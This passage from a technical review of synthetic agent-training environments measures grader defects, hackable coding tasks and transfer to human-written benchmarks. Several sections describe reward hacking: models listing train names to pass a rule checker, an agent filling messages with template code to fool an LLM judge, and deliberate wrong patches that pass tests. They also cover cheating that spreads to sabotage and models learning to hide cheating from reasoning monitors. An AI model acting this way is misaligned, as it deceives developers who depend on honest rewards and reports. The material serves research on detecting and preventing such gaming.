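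The same rejection rate can go with very different defect rates. If a gate discarded 42.5% of these candidates at random, 50% of those it kept would be defective. If instead 90% of the candidates were sound, and the gate passed 62% of the sound ones and 20% of the defective ones, it would reject about 42% of all candidates, and only 3.5% of those it kept would be defective.

The rejection rate becomes informative once the builder knows how often the gate itself errs. If the gate accepts a share A of all candidates, a share a of the sound ones and a share b of the unsound ones, then the share of sound candidates is

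s = (A − b) / (a − b)

and the residual defect rate is (1 − s) × b / A. A builder can estimate b by breaking the graders of sound environments on purpose and counting how many the gate accepts. The result is sensitive to errors in b, however. In the example, A is 0.575 and b is 0.20, which gives 17%. If the gate really passed 40% of unsound candidates, the same rejection rate would mean 47% defects. Deliberate faults are probably easier to catch than natural ones, so this method tends to give too low a figure.

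### What the published rates count

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 websites in six fields, including shopping and banking. Their pipeline used fixed rules and four GPT-4 reviewers to look for faults, then repaired them. A task counts as feasible if a search through the available actions finds a sequence that meets the task's completion condition.

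In one generated shop, the task was to buy a wireless mouse for less than $30. Every page looked plausible, but the mouse cost $24.99 on the list page and $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changed the page but not the cart's stored contents, and no button could place the order, so no agent could have completed the task.

Here are the rates that developers of several pipelines report:

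| Environments | Source | Starting point | What counts as passing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | Zhang and colleagues | Tasks in 500 generated websites | A search finds a way to complete the task | 48.6% before repair, 90.7% after three rounds, 94.8% at the end |
| Coding | *K2-Horizon* | 64,000 environments that had passed validation | A rating of high quality | 38,000 (59%) |
| All types | *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* | Several million tasks | The task is sound and among the hardest | Nearly one million |
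| Games | Zhang and colleagues | 100 themes | The game runs, then produces valid levels, then passes a comparison of two models | 90, then 87, then 65 |
| Tool-use worlds | Wang and colleagues | Each generated component | The database, sample data or server code runs | 88.3%, 88.2% and 86.8% |
| Terminal tasks | *Endless Terminals* | Roughly 6,500 candidates | OpenAI's o3 solves the task at least once in 16 attempts | 3,255 (about half) |

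These figures can't be ranked. The website pipeline repairs tasks instead of discarding them, so its 94.8% isn't a rejection rate. The K2 Team's 59% applies only to environments that had already passed validation, so it excludes those lost earlier. Reflection discards easy tasks along with broken ones, so most of what it rejects may be sound. *Endless Terminals* also drops tasks at the container stage, so the solver filter may not account for all of its losses.

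For the games, 90.0% of themes produced a game that ran, 96.7% of those games produced valid levels, and 74.7% of those passed the comparison of a weaker and a stronger model. The comparison caused 22 of the 35 rejections and may have discarded some sound games. The quality of the initial idea also mattered. People had reviewed 25 of the themes and asked for clearer rules, and 80% of those led to an accepted game, compared with 60% of the others. Some of this difference may be chance because so few themes were reviewed.

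Wang and colleagues call their figures first-attempt success rates in one place and associate them with self-correction in another. The average number of attempts supports the first description. If 11.7% of databases failed once and then ran on the second attempt, the average would be 1.117, and they report 1.12. The figures therefore show how often code ran the first time, not how many worlds the pipeline rejected.

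Their comparison of generating models shows how little such rates reveal about defects. They had three models build 100 worlds each:

| Generating model | Server code that ran | Worlds with bugs | Bugs per world |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 83% | 2.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 89% | 2.11 |
| Qwen3.5 | 77.0% | 100% | 3.82 |

Claude's code almost always ran, yet a larger share of its worlds had bugs than GPT-5's.

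### Defects left in generated environments

Few developers have looked for faults in environments that their own checks accepted. The results depend on what they counted and who did the counting:

| Accepted environments | Who looked for faults | What counts as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied websites by Chae and colleagues | Four graduate students | The grader is wrong | 24% |
| Generated websites by Zhang and colleagues | The researchers, by replaying tasks | The task can't be completed | 8.3% |
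| Tool-use worlds by Wang and colleagues | Two LLM judges | A bug blocks the task | 11.5% and 14.0% |
| Puzzle generators by Shi and colleagues, before model review | GPT-5.4 | The program has a bug | 44% |

The 8.3% figure for websites comes from a check that the repair loop could not influence. The loop stops when its search can complete every task, so its own figure of 94.8% feasible tasks might be too high. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a separate search program, which found 92.9% of tasks feasible, and replayed 240 tasks by hand, of which 91.7% worked. Both results are close to the loop's own. But the search stops as soon as the completion condition is true, so a condition that is true too early makes a task look feasible. The students' 24% may be higher because it covers wrong graders, while the 8.3% leaves out false accepts of this kind.

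The researchers also measured how many defects their checks miss, which almost nobody else reports. They labelled 1,286 defects by hand in 80 unrepaired websites and ran each checking method on those websites. When fixed rules reported a defect, they were right 96.1% of the time, but they found only 39.4% of the defects. A single GPT-4 reviewer found 66.7%, and the full set of rules and reviewers found 87.2%. A builder who relied on the rules alone would see few false alarms and might conclude that the websites had almost no defects.

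Removing defects doesn't always make the environments more usable. Rule-based checking cut the average number of defects per website from 12.4 to 9.8, but the share of tasks people completed fell from 36.9% to 27.2%. Bug counts are also a poor guide to how usable tool-use worlds are. In a comparison by Agent World Model's developers, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, Agent World Model had 4.13 bugs per world and EnvScaler had 1.82, but bugs blocked 14.0% of Agent World Model's tasks and 57.1% of EnvScaler's. Many bugs affect only unusual inputs that no task uses, such as missing values. When Wang and colleagues inspected their own worlds, 44% of the bugs involved such inputs.

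A random sample checked by hand can be small. If people find 17 faulty environments among 100, the true rate is probably between 11% and 26%. If they find none, it is probably below about 3%. The people checking should also submit wrong work to each grader.

### How many tasks accept a wrong patch

The most thorough measurement of false accepts covers human-written tests. Rajan had models attack 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the first 50 in the set minus one whose correct fix failed in the test setup. For each task, the attacking model received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and, in the main runs, part of the correct fix. It proposed up to three wrong patches and rated its confidence that each would pass. Patches rated at least 7 out of 10 then ran in the task's container.

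Rajan compared each passing patch with the correct fix. A program first removed patches whose changed lines matched the fix, ignoring spaces and comments. For the others, a model wrote a script that called the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs. The script ran twice on the correct fix, to exclude inputs whose results vary, and once on each patch. A task counts as hackable if at least one passing patch gives a different result from the correct fix.

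Claude Sonnet 4 produced passing patches for 14 tasks. For three of them, the only passing patches were the correct fix, so 11 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. Without comparing the patches to the correct fix, the rate would have been 28.6%. One hackable task required the web framework Django to send binary data from a memory buffer. The patch sent the word "memoryview" regardless of what the buffer contained, and it passed the tests.

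The rate changed a great deal with the attacker:

| Attacker | Tasks with any different result | Tasks with a different result on a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the correct fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the correct fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tasks and their tests were identical in all three rows. The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages over three runs, and 35 of the 49 tasks (71%) were hackable in at least one run. A hackability rate therefore depends on the attacker and the number of attempts as well as the tests, and it means little unless the attacker and the number of attempts are reported. The hardening study's 22% for terminal tasks likewise depends on the three models that attacked them.

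The right-hand column may be safer to quote, because a patch that differs only on a case the issue never mentions can be a valid alternative. A person who read Sonnet 4's passing patches found a clear hack in 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%). Nobody read the 179 differing patches by Sonnet 5.5. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

The audit partly measures how easy the tasks are. Across 134 sets of published results, models solved the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. This gap isn't clear evidence that models gain from weak tests, because it was almost as large, 27.1 points, for the tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 produced any passing patch, right or wrong. An attacker can't hack a task whose tests it can't pass, so hard tasks look safe. A pipeline that compares the hackability of two sets of tasks should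 compare tasks of equal difficulty.

Defects also remain after repair. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing SWE-bench Pro to produce SWE-bench Pro V2. Sonnet 5.5, given one attempt without the tests and one with them, still hacked 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version. Another 35 had passing patches that Rajan's scripts could not classify. The same kind of attack succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE 1.1, another coding benchmark, and on 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1.

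### Wrong fixes that earned a reward

Hackability shows how many tasks could reward a wrong patch. How often this happened in practice is a separate question. Rajan ran rewarded patches from two training sets against the correct fixes in the same way:

| Training set | Patches compared | Different result on a case in the issue | Judged a wrong fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 169 (19.4%) | 60 (6.9%) |
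| R2E-Gym | 485 | 81 (16.7%) | 26 (5.4%) |

Most of the differences in the third column were harmless, such as a different order or format. A model gave the "wrong" verdicts, and a second model sometimes disagreed. For SWE-smith, 6.4% were judged wrong by both models and 10.5% by at least one.

The table leaves out patches with the same text as the correct fix. Including them would lower the rates to roughly 6.4% for SWE-smith and 4.6% for R2E-Gym, if the samples are typical.

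Neither rate can be used as an estimate of the defect rate of generated graders. SWE-smith reuses each project's own tests, so its 6.9% mostly reflects tests that people wrote. R2E-Gym builds tasks from real changes to software projects, and its method also allows tests written by a model. Rajan doesn't separate the two kinds of test, so we can't tell from the results which kind accepts more wrong patches.

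These rates are much lower than the 57.8% in the attack experiment because these agents were trying to solve the task, while the attackers were told not to. The rate depends just as much on how an audit defines a wrong patch. On DeepSWE 1.1, Rajan judged 12 of 1,344 passing patches wrong (0.9%), while an audit called TestJack rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. TestJack generates tests for requirements a patch may break and keeps a test if the correct fix passes it. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it differed on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed that it was wrong. The two audits also used different models and attempts, so the true rate could lie anywhere between them.

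A later sample of 384 rewarded attempts from Open-SWE-Traces, a collection published by Nvidia, had nine wrong fixes (2.3%). Rajan treats this as a lower bound. Counting eight more cases that only one model flagged as wrong would raise the rate to 4.4%. In two of the nine, the tests covered only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch that did not address the issue at all received the full reward.

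## What training on faulty graders teaches a model

The damage from a false accept depends on whether the agent can repeat what it did and earn the same reward again. If the grader erred by chance, the next identical attempt will probably fail, and the error only slows learning. If the grader always accepts a certain kind of wrong work, training can teach the agent to produce that work habitually.

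### Random errors and repeatable ones

Suppose a grader accepts wrong work with probability a and rejects correct work with probability b, however the agent went about it. A method that gives a correct result in a share p of attempts then earns an average reward of

a + p(1 − a − b).

If a grader passes some failed attempts and fails some successful ones, the better method still gets a higher average reward as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%. But the gap between methods shrinks. If two methods succeed 50% and 30% of the time and both error rates are 10%, their average rewards are 0.50 and 0.34, so the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.16. Training then needs roughly 1/0.8², or 1.6 times, as many attempts to tell the methods apart as it would with an error-free grader. If both error rates are 30%, it needs about six times as many.

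*BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* gives examples of noisy grading on science questions. When the stored answer was 3.5 m/s, the judge only sometimes accepted 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s. An agent could also lose the reward for using 9.81 m/s² for gravity when the stored answer was based on 9.8. Reflection rewrote the questions to specify the units, precision and constants.

A shortcut that the grader always accepts earns a reward of 1, so it earns more on average than honest work on any task where honest work sometimes fails. If one attempt in 100 tries the shortcut, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain it, but GRPO reinforces it whenever it appears and at least one other attempt in the group fails. The boost is largest when all the other attempts fail, so shortcuts should spread fastest on hard tasks, which pipelines try to select. In *Maco-RL*, malformed tool calls spread to every office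 attempt in a batch after only two training steps.

A model that guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions gets each reward by luck, but it is right about half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average for almost no work. Reflection also penalises long replies, so a short lucky guess scores higher than a correct derivation. Reflection removed questions that a model could guess, including multiple-choice questions and those with common answers such as 0, 1 or π. It also limited most answers to 200 characters, partly to stop the model from hedging.

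### One small agent, raw and repaired websites

Zhang and colleagues, who generated the 500 websites described in the previous section, measured how much broken environments harm training. They trained the same small agent on raw and on repaired sites. The agent has fewer than 10 million parameters, reads a page's structure as text and chooses among the available clicks and entries. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares rewards with a second network's predictions instead of with other attempts at the same task.

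They then tested the agent, without further training, on three benchmarks that they had not generated. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Training | WebArena (180 tasks) | WebShop (500 tasks) | MiniWoB++ (560 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sites | 12.4 | 29.6 | 38.9 |
| Repaired sites, reward only for finishing | 14.7 | 37.2 | 48.5 |
| Repaired sites, with added rewards for progress | 18.6 | 43.8 | 55.4 |

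The first two rows give the closest estimate of what the repairs contributed, although Zhang and colleagues don't say which reward the agent on raw sites received. The gains are 7.6 points on WebShop, 9.6 on MiniWoB++ and 2.3 on WebArena, the last of which is within the margin of error. A copy of the agent trained only to imitate example attempts scored 11.9, 30.4 and 39.8, and reinforcement learning on raw sites did no better.

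Other runs show which faults did the harm. When the researchers left out the check that each task can be completed, the share of possible tasks fell from 94.8% to 75.6%, and the agent's success rate on unseen generated sites fell from 58.7% to 38.5%. Faulty data also lowered the success rate. A language model proposes each change to a site's database, and code rejects changes that break the site's rules. Without that code, almost as many tasks remained possible, but the success rate fell from 58.7% to 48.1%.

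The researchers also put one type of fault at a time back into repaired sites, retraining the agent each time. Missing buttons and unreachable forms lowered its success most, although they are fairly rare in raw sites. Placeholder text and malformed values are the most common faults, but many of them did little harm.

This evidence is mostly about impossible tasks, which act as noise. PPO's second network can't detect that a shop's checkout is broken, so it predicts some chance of success there. Correct clicks then receive less reward than predicted, and training makes them less likely. GRPO should be less affected, because impossible tasks produce no update. The harm to a pipeline that uses GRPO may therefore be smaller than these figures suggest and consist mainly of wasted computing. The agent is also far smaller than a language model, which starts with some knowledge of how shops work.

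### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) studies a false accept that a model can repeat. Each task describes some trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual checker applies the rule to the listed trains and compares the results with the labels.

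A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name. To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues give every train and car a new name and run the same answer again. Colours and other properties stay the same, so a real rule still works:

| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it has a red car | Passes | Passes |
| train0 is eastbound, train3 is eastbound | Passes | Fails |
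| A train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or car3_1 | Passes | Fails |

Someone who skims the output could mistake the third answer for a rule. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave an answer of this kind.

GPT-5 used a shortcut in 4 of 1,000 tasks, and the smaller GPT-5 nano did so in 368. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano found a real rule in 3% and used a shortcut in 74%. GPT-5 mini used no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and more than 80 at the highest. The models that had not been trained on checkable rewards, including GPT-4o and the Ministral family, used no shortcuts.

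Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with such rewards use shortcuts. Their data support a weaker claim. Two of the three OLMo models also used no shortcuts despite having this training, while the third, which was trained the same way for longer, used 13. The researchers also only presume how OpenAI trained its models.

The training experiment is better evidence of the cause because only the checker differed between runs. It compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, each trained for about 500 steps, one rewarded on the original names and the other on the new names. For the copy rewarded on the original names, scores on both sets of names rose together until about step 250. After that, its score on the original names kept climbing while its score on the new names levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the renaming checker,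 the gap stayed near zero. The result comes from one model and one type of task.

An audit at step 200 would have found nothing wrong with the checker, because the model had not yet learned to exploit it. The checker's flaw is simple to fix for generated puzzles, because a program can rename arbitrary objects before it grades each answer.

### Fooling the model that grades

When a language model does the grading, the agent can learn to exploit that model's weaknesses. Froger and colleagues saw this when they used an early version of the Gaia2 grader as a reward. The grader uses code to check exact values such as email identifiers, and an LLM judge to compare free text with the reference. In the benchmark's search tasks, only the final message to the user counts, so the reward depended almost entirely on the judge's assessment of that message.

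In one example, the agent had to find which contact the user had the most events with. It said it could now count the events, then filled the message with nested template code that named no contact. The judge accepted the message. The code grew more complex during training, which suggests that longer and more tangled messages were more likely to pass.

Adding an identically worded check on message style to every task stopped the behaviour in later runs. People wrote these tasks, so the problem can also occur outside generated environments.

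The finished grader's 99% precision may not hold during training, because it was measured on labelled attempts from various models run on the benchmark. Training against a grader pushes an agent toward wrong attempts that the grader accepts, and the agent's later attempts may look nothing like the labelled ones.

### Whether the habit spreads

GPT-5 mini used its shortcuts in an ordinary test with no reward at stake. A model might therefore carry a habit learned from one grader into other work, though the cause of GPT-5 mini's shortcuts is uncertain.

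In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, through extra training documents or its prompt, and then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that no grader had rewarded: it cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage code. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversations, but the misbehaviour persisted in agent tasks.

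The experiment shows that the spread can happen, but not how many faulty graders it takes. The researchers deliberately taught the model about cheating, while most pipelines try to keep shortcuts out. Rajan's audits found that 2% to 7% of rewarded patches were wrong, and some may be honest mistakes from which a model learns nothing general about cheating.

One remedy in the Anthropic study was to prevent the model from cheating. Another was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With the second remedy, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the other misbehaviour. That misbehaviour therefore seems to depend partly on how the model interprets the cheating. A builder can't rely on the second remedy alone, because the model still learns to pass tests without doing the work.

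### Judging attempts during training

Some shortcuts appear only after hundreds of training steps, so checks on the environments can't catch them all. Reflection also checks Beam's attempts during training. When a software submission passes the tests, an LLM judge examines the submitted code and the grader for signs of reward hacking. If it finds a successful hack, the reward becomes 0.

The judge can only take a reward away, so an agent that fools it still has to pass the tests. In Gaia2's search tasks, fooling the judge was enough to earn the reward. Reviewing only the passing attempts also saves compute.

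A judge like this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 passing attempts are hacks, and the judge catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the honest attempts. The share of hacks among rewarded attempts falls from 20% to about 5%, and 16 honest attempts lose their reward. But the judge misses the other 40 hacks, so further training favours hacks like them. When Reflection observes new hacks, it removes the tasks in which they appear.

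Beam's judge is a separate model that doesn't change as the agent learns, and Reflection keeps numbered versions of its criteria. In the strictest configuration, if a request to the judge keeps failing, the whole attempt fails, so an unreviewed pass can't earn a reward. If that failure counts as a 0, the agent would be penalized for honest work during an outage. Leaving the attempt out of the update, as *Maco-RL* does after a crash, would avoid this.

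Reflection also compares attempts at the same task. Different grades for nearly identical patches suggest noise, and suspicious passes suggest a gap in the tests. If every attempt fails, another judge checks for a broken environment or an unclear instruction.

A judge's cut-off score has to suit the environment. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), each judge receives a description of how the grader works and a list of manipulative behaviours, then rates the attempt from 0 to 10. Judges use different parts of the scale, so the researchers calibrate each one separately for each environment. This would be impractical with thousands of generated environments, so a builder would probably have to calibrate by type of grader.

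A monitor can also read the agent's reasoning, where a plan to cheat may be easier to see than in the finished code. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that training on deliberately wrong rewards makes this reasoning less useful to a monitor. One such reward is given only to programs that pass some of their tests and fail others. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating can teach it to cheat without mentioning it. It is therefore safer to use the reasoning to diagnose cheating and keep it out of the reward.

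A safeguard that takes fewer resources is a second, stricter grader that never affects the reward. For a software task, it could run extra hidden tests on a sample of passing patches. If the two graders' scores diverge, as they did in the train puzzles after step 250, the builder can pause the run, read the attempts they scored differently and repair the first grader.

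## Whether training in generated environments carries over to human-built tests

After training in generated environments, an agent usually does much better on new tasks from the same generator. In *Endless Terminals*, reinforcement learning raised the pass rate of Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-7B from 10.7% to 53.3% on generated tasks held back from training. The same model gained much less on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a human-curated test with 89 tasks, where its pass rate rose from 2.2% to 3.4%, or about one more task.

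### What would show transfer

Strong evidence would come from a study that scores the same model before and after training, with the same scaffold, on a human-written test that does not overlap with the training tasks. The study should also train a second copy of the model for equally long on other data, because a model with little practice in using tools may improve with almost any practice. Without that comparison, a gain shows only that training helped, and the generated environments may have contributed little to it.

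The gain also has to be larger than the noise. Ivison and colleagues ran each model three times on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the same test, and still had standard errors of nearly two points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a gain below roughly five points could be due to chance.

### Scores before and after

Most of the pipelines below appeared in earlier sections. A newer one is *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which agents look up real online services, write working imitations of them and test the code. It has only 85 environments with 842 tools. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved.

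| Environments by | Model trained | Environments used | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (Agent World Model) | Qwen3-4B | 526 | τ²-bench | 15.8 | 22.6 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 526 | τ²-bench | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 526 | τ²-bench | 36.7 | 39.0 |
| Xu and colleagues (EnvFactory) | Qwen3-4B | 85 | τ²-bench | 25.3 | 30.1 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 85 | τ²-bench | 32.3 | 33.7 |
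| *Endless Terminals* | Llama-3.2-3B | up to 3,255 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| | Qwen3-8B, after supervised training | up to 3,255 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Shen and colleagues (SETA) | Qwen3-8B | 560 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.1 | 10.7 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 560 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.0 | 43.0 |
| Ivison and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 13,565 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.5 | 29.6 |
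| | Qwen3.6-27B | 13,565 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.6 | 43.9 |

Every score in the table rose, but several gains are within the noise. Only Ivison and colleagues used the same recipe to train copies of one model on many other sets of tasks. Wang and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same tasks with simulated tool replies, which tests the effect of how the tools run but not of where the tasks came from. Shen and colleagues trained no comparison model and compared their result with scores published by others.

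Some scores also fell, which the averages don't show. In telecommunications, one of the three τ²-bench domains, Xu and colleagues' 8B model fell from 21.9% to 13.2%, and their 1.7B model fell from 22.8% to 16.7%. Wang and colleagues' 8B model got worse on questions that test whether a model invents tool calls. The researchers attribute this to a reward that always encouraged calling a tool and never rewarded refusing.

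### Learning the set-up instead of the skill

Agent World Model's largest gains are on BFCL v3, a public test of whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, their 8B model's overall score rose from 53.8 to 65.9. Its score rose from 53.6 to 80.3 on questions that need few tool calls, but only from 43.9 to 45.0 on the hardest questions.

A model would show this pattern if it had mainly learned the call format the test requires. Wang and colleagues adapted each test so that the agent calls every tool through the same two general functions it used throughout training.

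Xu and colleagues later tested the released models in their own set-up. On BFCL's single-turn questions, the untrained 8B model scored 84.3 and the version trained with Agent World Model scored 84.8. In Wang and colleagues' earlier tests, the untrained model scored only about 60 on what appear to be the same questions, split into two groups, and training added 14 points on one group and 21 on the other. Most of that gain therefore seems to come from the model getting used to an unfamiliar format.

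The two sets of results for longer conversations disagree as well:

| Model and test | Wang and colleagues' set-up, before and after | Xu and colleagues' set-up, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, τ²-bench | 15.8, 22.6 | 25.3, 22.4 |
| 8B, τ²-bench | 26.4, 33.5 | 32.3, 28.4 |
| 4B, BFCL multi-turn | 39.4, 38.0 | 33.5, 40.8 |
| 8B, BFCL multi-turn | 43.9, 45.0 | 41.3, 42.3 |

On τ²-bench, the trained 4B model scores about the same in both set-ups, but the untrained model scores 15.8 in one and 25.3 in the other. Training therefore raises the score by seven points in the first set-up and lowers it by three in the second. Xu and colleagues have a competing collection, and the two groups may have used different versions of τ²-bench or different models to play the customer. Even so, whether training raises or lowers the score should not depend on who runs the test.

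The 8B model trained in EnvScaler, the collection of 191 tool-use worlds, scored 17 points below the untrained model on BFCL in Wang and colleagues' tests. But in Xu and colleagues' tests, it matched the untrained model on single-turn questions and beat it by more than ten points on multi-turn ones.

The gain from training also depends on how much history the agent sees. Wang and colleagues show the agent only the last three turns, in both training and testing. When they used full histories for both instead, with the same environments, their 4B model scored 55.4 on BFCL and 15.9 on τ²-bench, barely above the untrained model's 54.9 and 15.8. When they trained the model on short histories and tested it on full ones, its τ²-bench score fell to 9.4.

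Testing a trained model in scaffolds that it has never seen is a simple way to measure this problem. Ivison and colleagues did so on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of 100 tasks meant for quick comparisons:

| Scaffold | Qwen3.5-9B | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used in training | 49.4 | 65.6 | 16.2 |
| OpenHands | 29.0 | 42.7 | 13.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 44.9 | 57.8 | 12.9 |
| Terminus-2 | 37.9 | 46.1 | 8.2 |

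At least half of the gain remains in every scaffold. The smallest gain is with Terminus-2, which makes the agent send raw keystrokes to the terminal, a format that is difficult for small models. A builder can get these results without further training, and they are much better evidence of a general skill than a score in the training scaffold alone.

### Examples from a stronger model

Many projects first train a model to imitate recorded attempts, often by a stronger model, and then use reinforcement learning, so a before-and-after comparison combines the effects of both. Xu and colleagues report scores after each stage. On BFCL's multi-turn questions, imitation raised their 4B model's score from 33.5 to 44.3 and reinforcement learning raised it to 48.5, so more than two thirds of the gain came from imitation. On MCP-Atlas, which uses real tool servers, imitation raised the 8B model's score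 from 5.2 to 8.3 and reinforcement learning raised it to 13.8, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning without the examples was less reliable. It raised the 4B model's BFCL multi-turn score to 41.4, but on τ²-bench the 4B model fell from 25.3 to 24.8 and the 8B model from 32.3 to 29.1.

The recorded conversations in *EnvFactory* come from the same generated worlds, so they are still evidence for building such worlds, but they don't show that the graders were good enough to train on. The same is true of Castellani and colleagues' simulated tools, which they used only for supervised examples. *ASTRA* combines both stages and reports the best results among models of similar size, but comparing finished models doesn't show how much each stage contributed.

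Imitation can also match reinforcement learning for small models. Shen and colleagues list a rival 8B model, Nemotron-Terminal-8B, that trained only on more than 254,000 attempts by a stronger model. It scores 13.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 10.7% for their own model. Whether imitation helps depends on the model being trained. Ivison and colleagues found that a large mixture of supervised examples raised the older Qwen3-8B's score on Terminal-Bench Lite from 7.3 to 16.4 but lowered the newer Qwen3.5-9B's from 41.9 to 31.3, probably because many of the examples came from models that were weak by comparison.

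For this reason, they trained the Qwen3.5 models directly on the environments, so imitation can't explain those gains. *Endless Terminals* separates imitation from reinforcement learning in another way. Its best model had already learned from 15,000 attempts by the stronger GLM-4.6 before the researchers first scored it, so the rise from 1.1% to 6.7% came from reinforcement learning. The two models without that preparation gained only 2.2 and 1.2 points.

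### Small models with room to improve

A model that fails nearly every task can improve a lot by learning a few basic habits, such as issuing valid commands and checking that a file exists. Shen and colleagues report a 3.3-fold improvement for their 8B model, comparing its best run after training with its best run before. On average, the model solved about three of the 89 tasks before training and between nine and ten after.

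The base model also ran with its reasoning mode turned off, because long reasoning used up the space available for a reply. During training, the model learned to plan before issuing commands. In one web server setup task, the untrained model wrote 678 tokens and passed one of eight tests, while the trained model wrote 15,709 tokens and passed all eight. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reasoning the model could already do. That can't explain all of it, since the untrained model also passed only one test with reasoning turned on.

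Ivison and colleagues applied one recipe to four sizes of model and found that the gain varied with the starting score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the 2B model rose from 1.9 to 5.3, the 4B model from 15.5 to 24.6 and the 9B model from 20.5 to 29.6. The 27B model barely changed, from 43.6 to 43.9. On Terminal-Bench Lite, the 27B model gained 3.2 points, compared with 16.2 for the 9B model.

The mid-sized models improved the most. The smallest model presumably fails so many tasks that it rarely earns a reward, and the largest can already do much of what the environments teach. The 27B model also belongs to a newer generation than the others, and Ivison and colleagues attribute its lack of improvement to its stronger starting performance.

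DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which started at 40%, gained three points with a reported spread of 2.5. Its chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts rose from 54% to 58%. There is little published evidence that generated environments like those researchers have released improve a model that already solves 40% of Terminal-Bench. Harder environments might help. The results don't show whether the private collections of large developers would.

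### Tasks that resemble the test

Generated terminal tasks often look like Terminal-Bench because their designers want models to do well on it. Shen and colleagues store each task in Harbor, a file format for agent tasks. Ivison and colleagues use Harbor's software to run Terminal-Bench. A model trained on such tasks could learn what they usually require and how their tests usually check the result.

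Copying of test tasks is the easier problem to rule out. *Endless Terminals* generated its tasks before the release of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Ivison and colleagues found no run of 13 tokens shared between their task descriptions and those of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Only one of the six other sets they searched overlapped with the test, in at most 0.5% of the set's tasks. This search would miss a test task that a model had reworded.

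The best evidence that gains don't come only from training tasks resembling the test is a result from Ivison and colleagues. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on SWE-smith, whose tasks are bug repairs in software projects and have little to do with Terminal-Bench. The model's Terminal-Bench score still rose from 20.5 to 27.3, three quarters as large a gain as it made with their own training set. In contrast, training on one set built for terminal agents lowered the score to 15.9.

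Very different tasks produced very similar gains, so most of the gain seems to come from practice at working in a terminal with a reward at the end, and little of it can be credited to any single pipeline. Training on Ivison and colleagues' own set gave the best results on both tests, but several other sets were within the margin of error on Terminal-Bench 2.1. For each model, they reported the saved version with the highest Terminal-Bench Lite score. This inflates every trained model's Lite result, so the 2.1 results are safer to quote.

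Ivison and colleagues then tested the 9B model on tasks their generator had not targeted. Its score rose from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 72.2% to 93.3% on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The untrained model scored 67.5% on the AIME without a terminal, so access to one added about five points before any training. After training, the model used the terminal for geometry problems, which the untrained model did not do.

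Shen and colleagues also found gains on related coding tests, where a task counted as solved if one of four attempts passed. Their model solved 24 of 100 C-to-Rust translation tasks, up from 15, and 12 of 80 small repair tasks, up from 6. On a test of compiling real software, it solved 6 of 15 tasks, up from 1, which is a large percentage gain on very few tasks. All of these tests involve code, so they don't show transfer to agent work in general.

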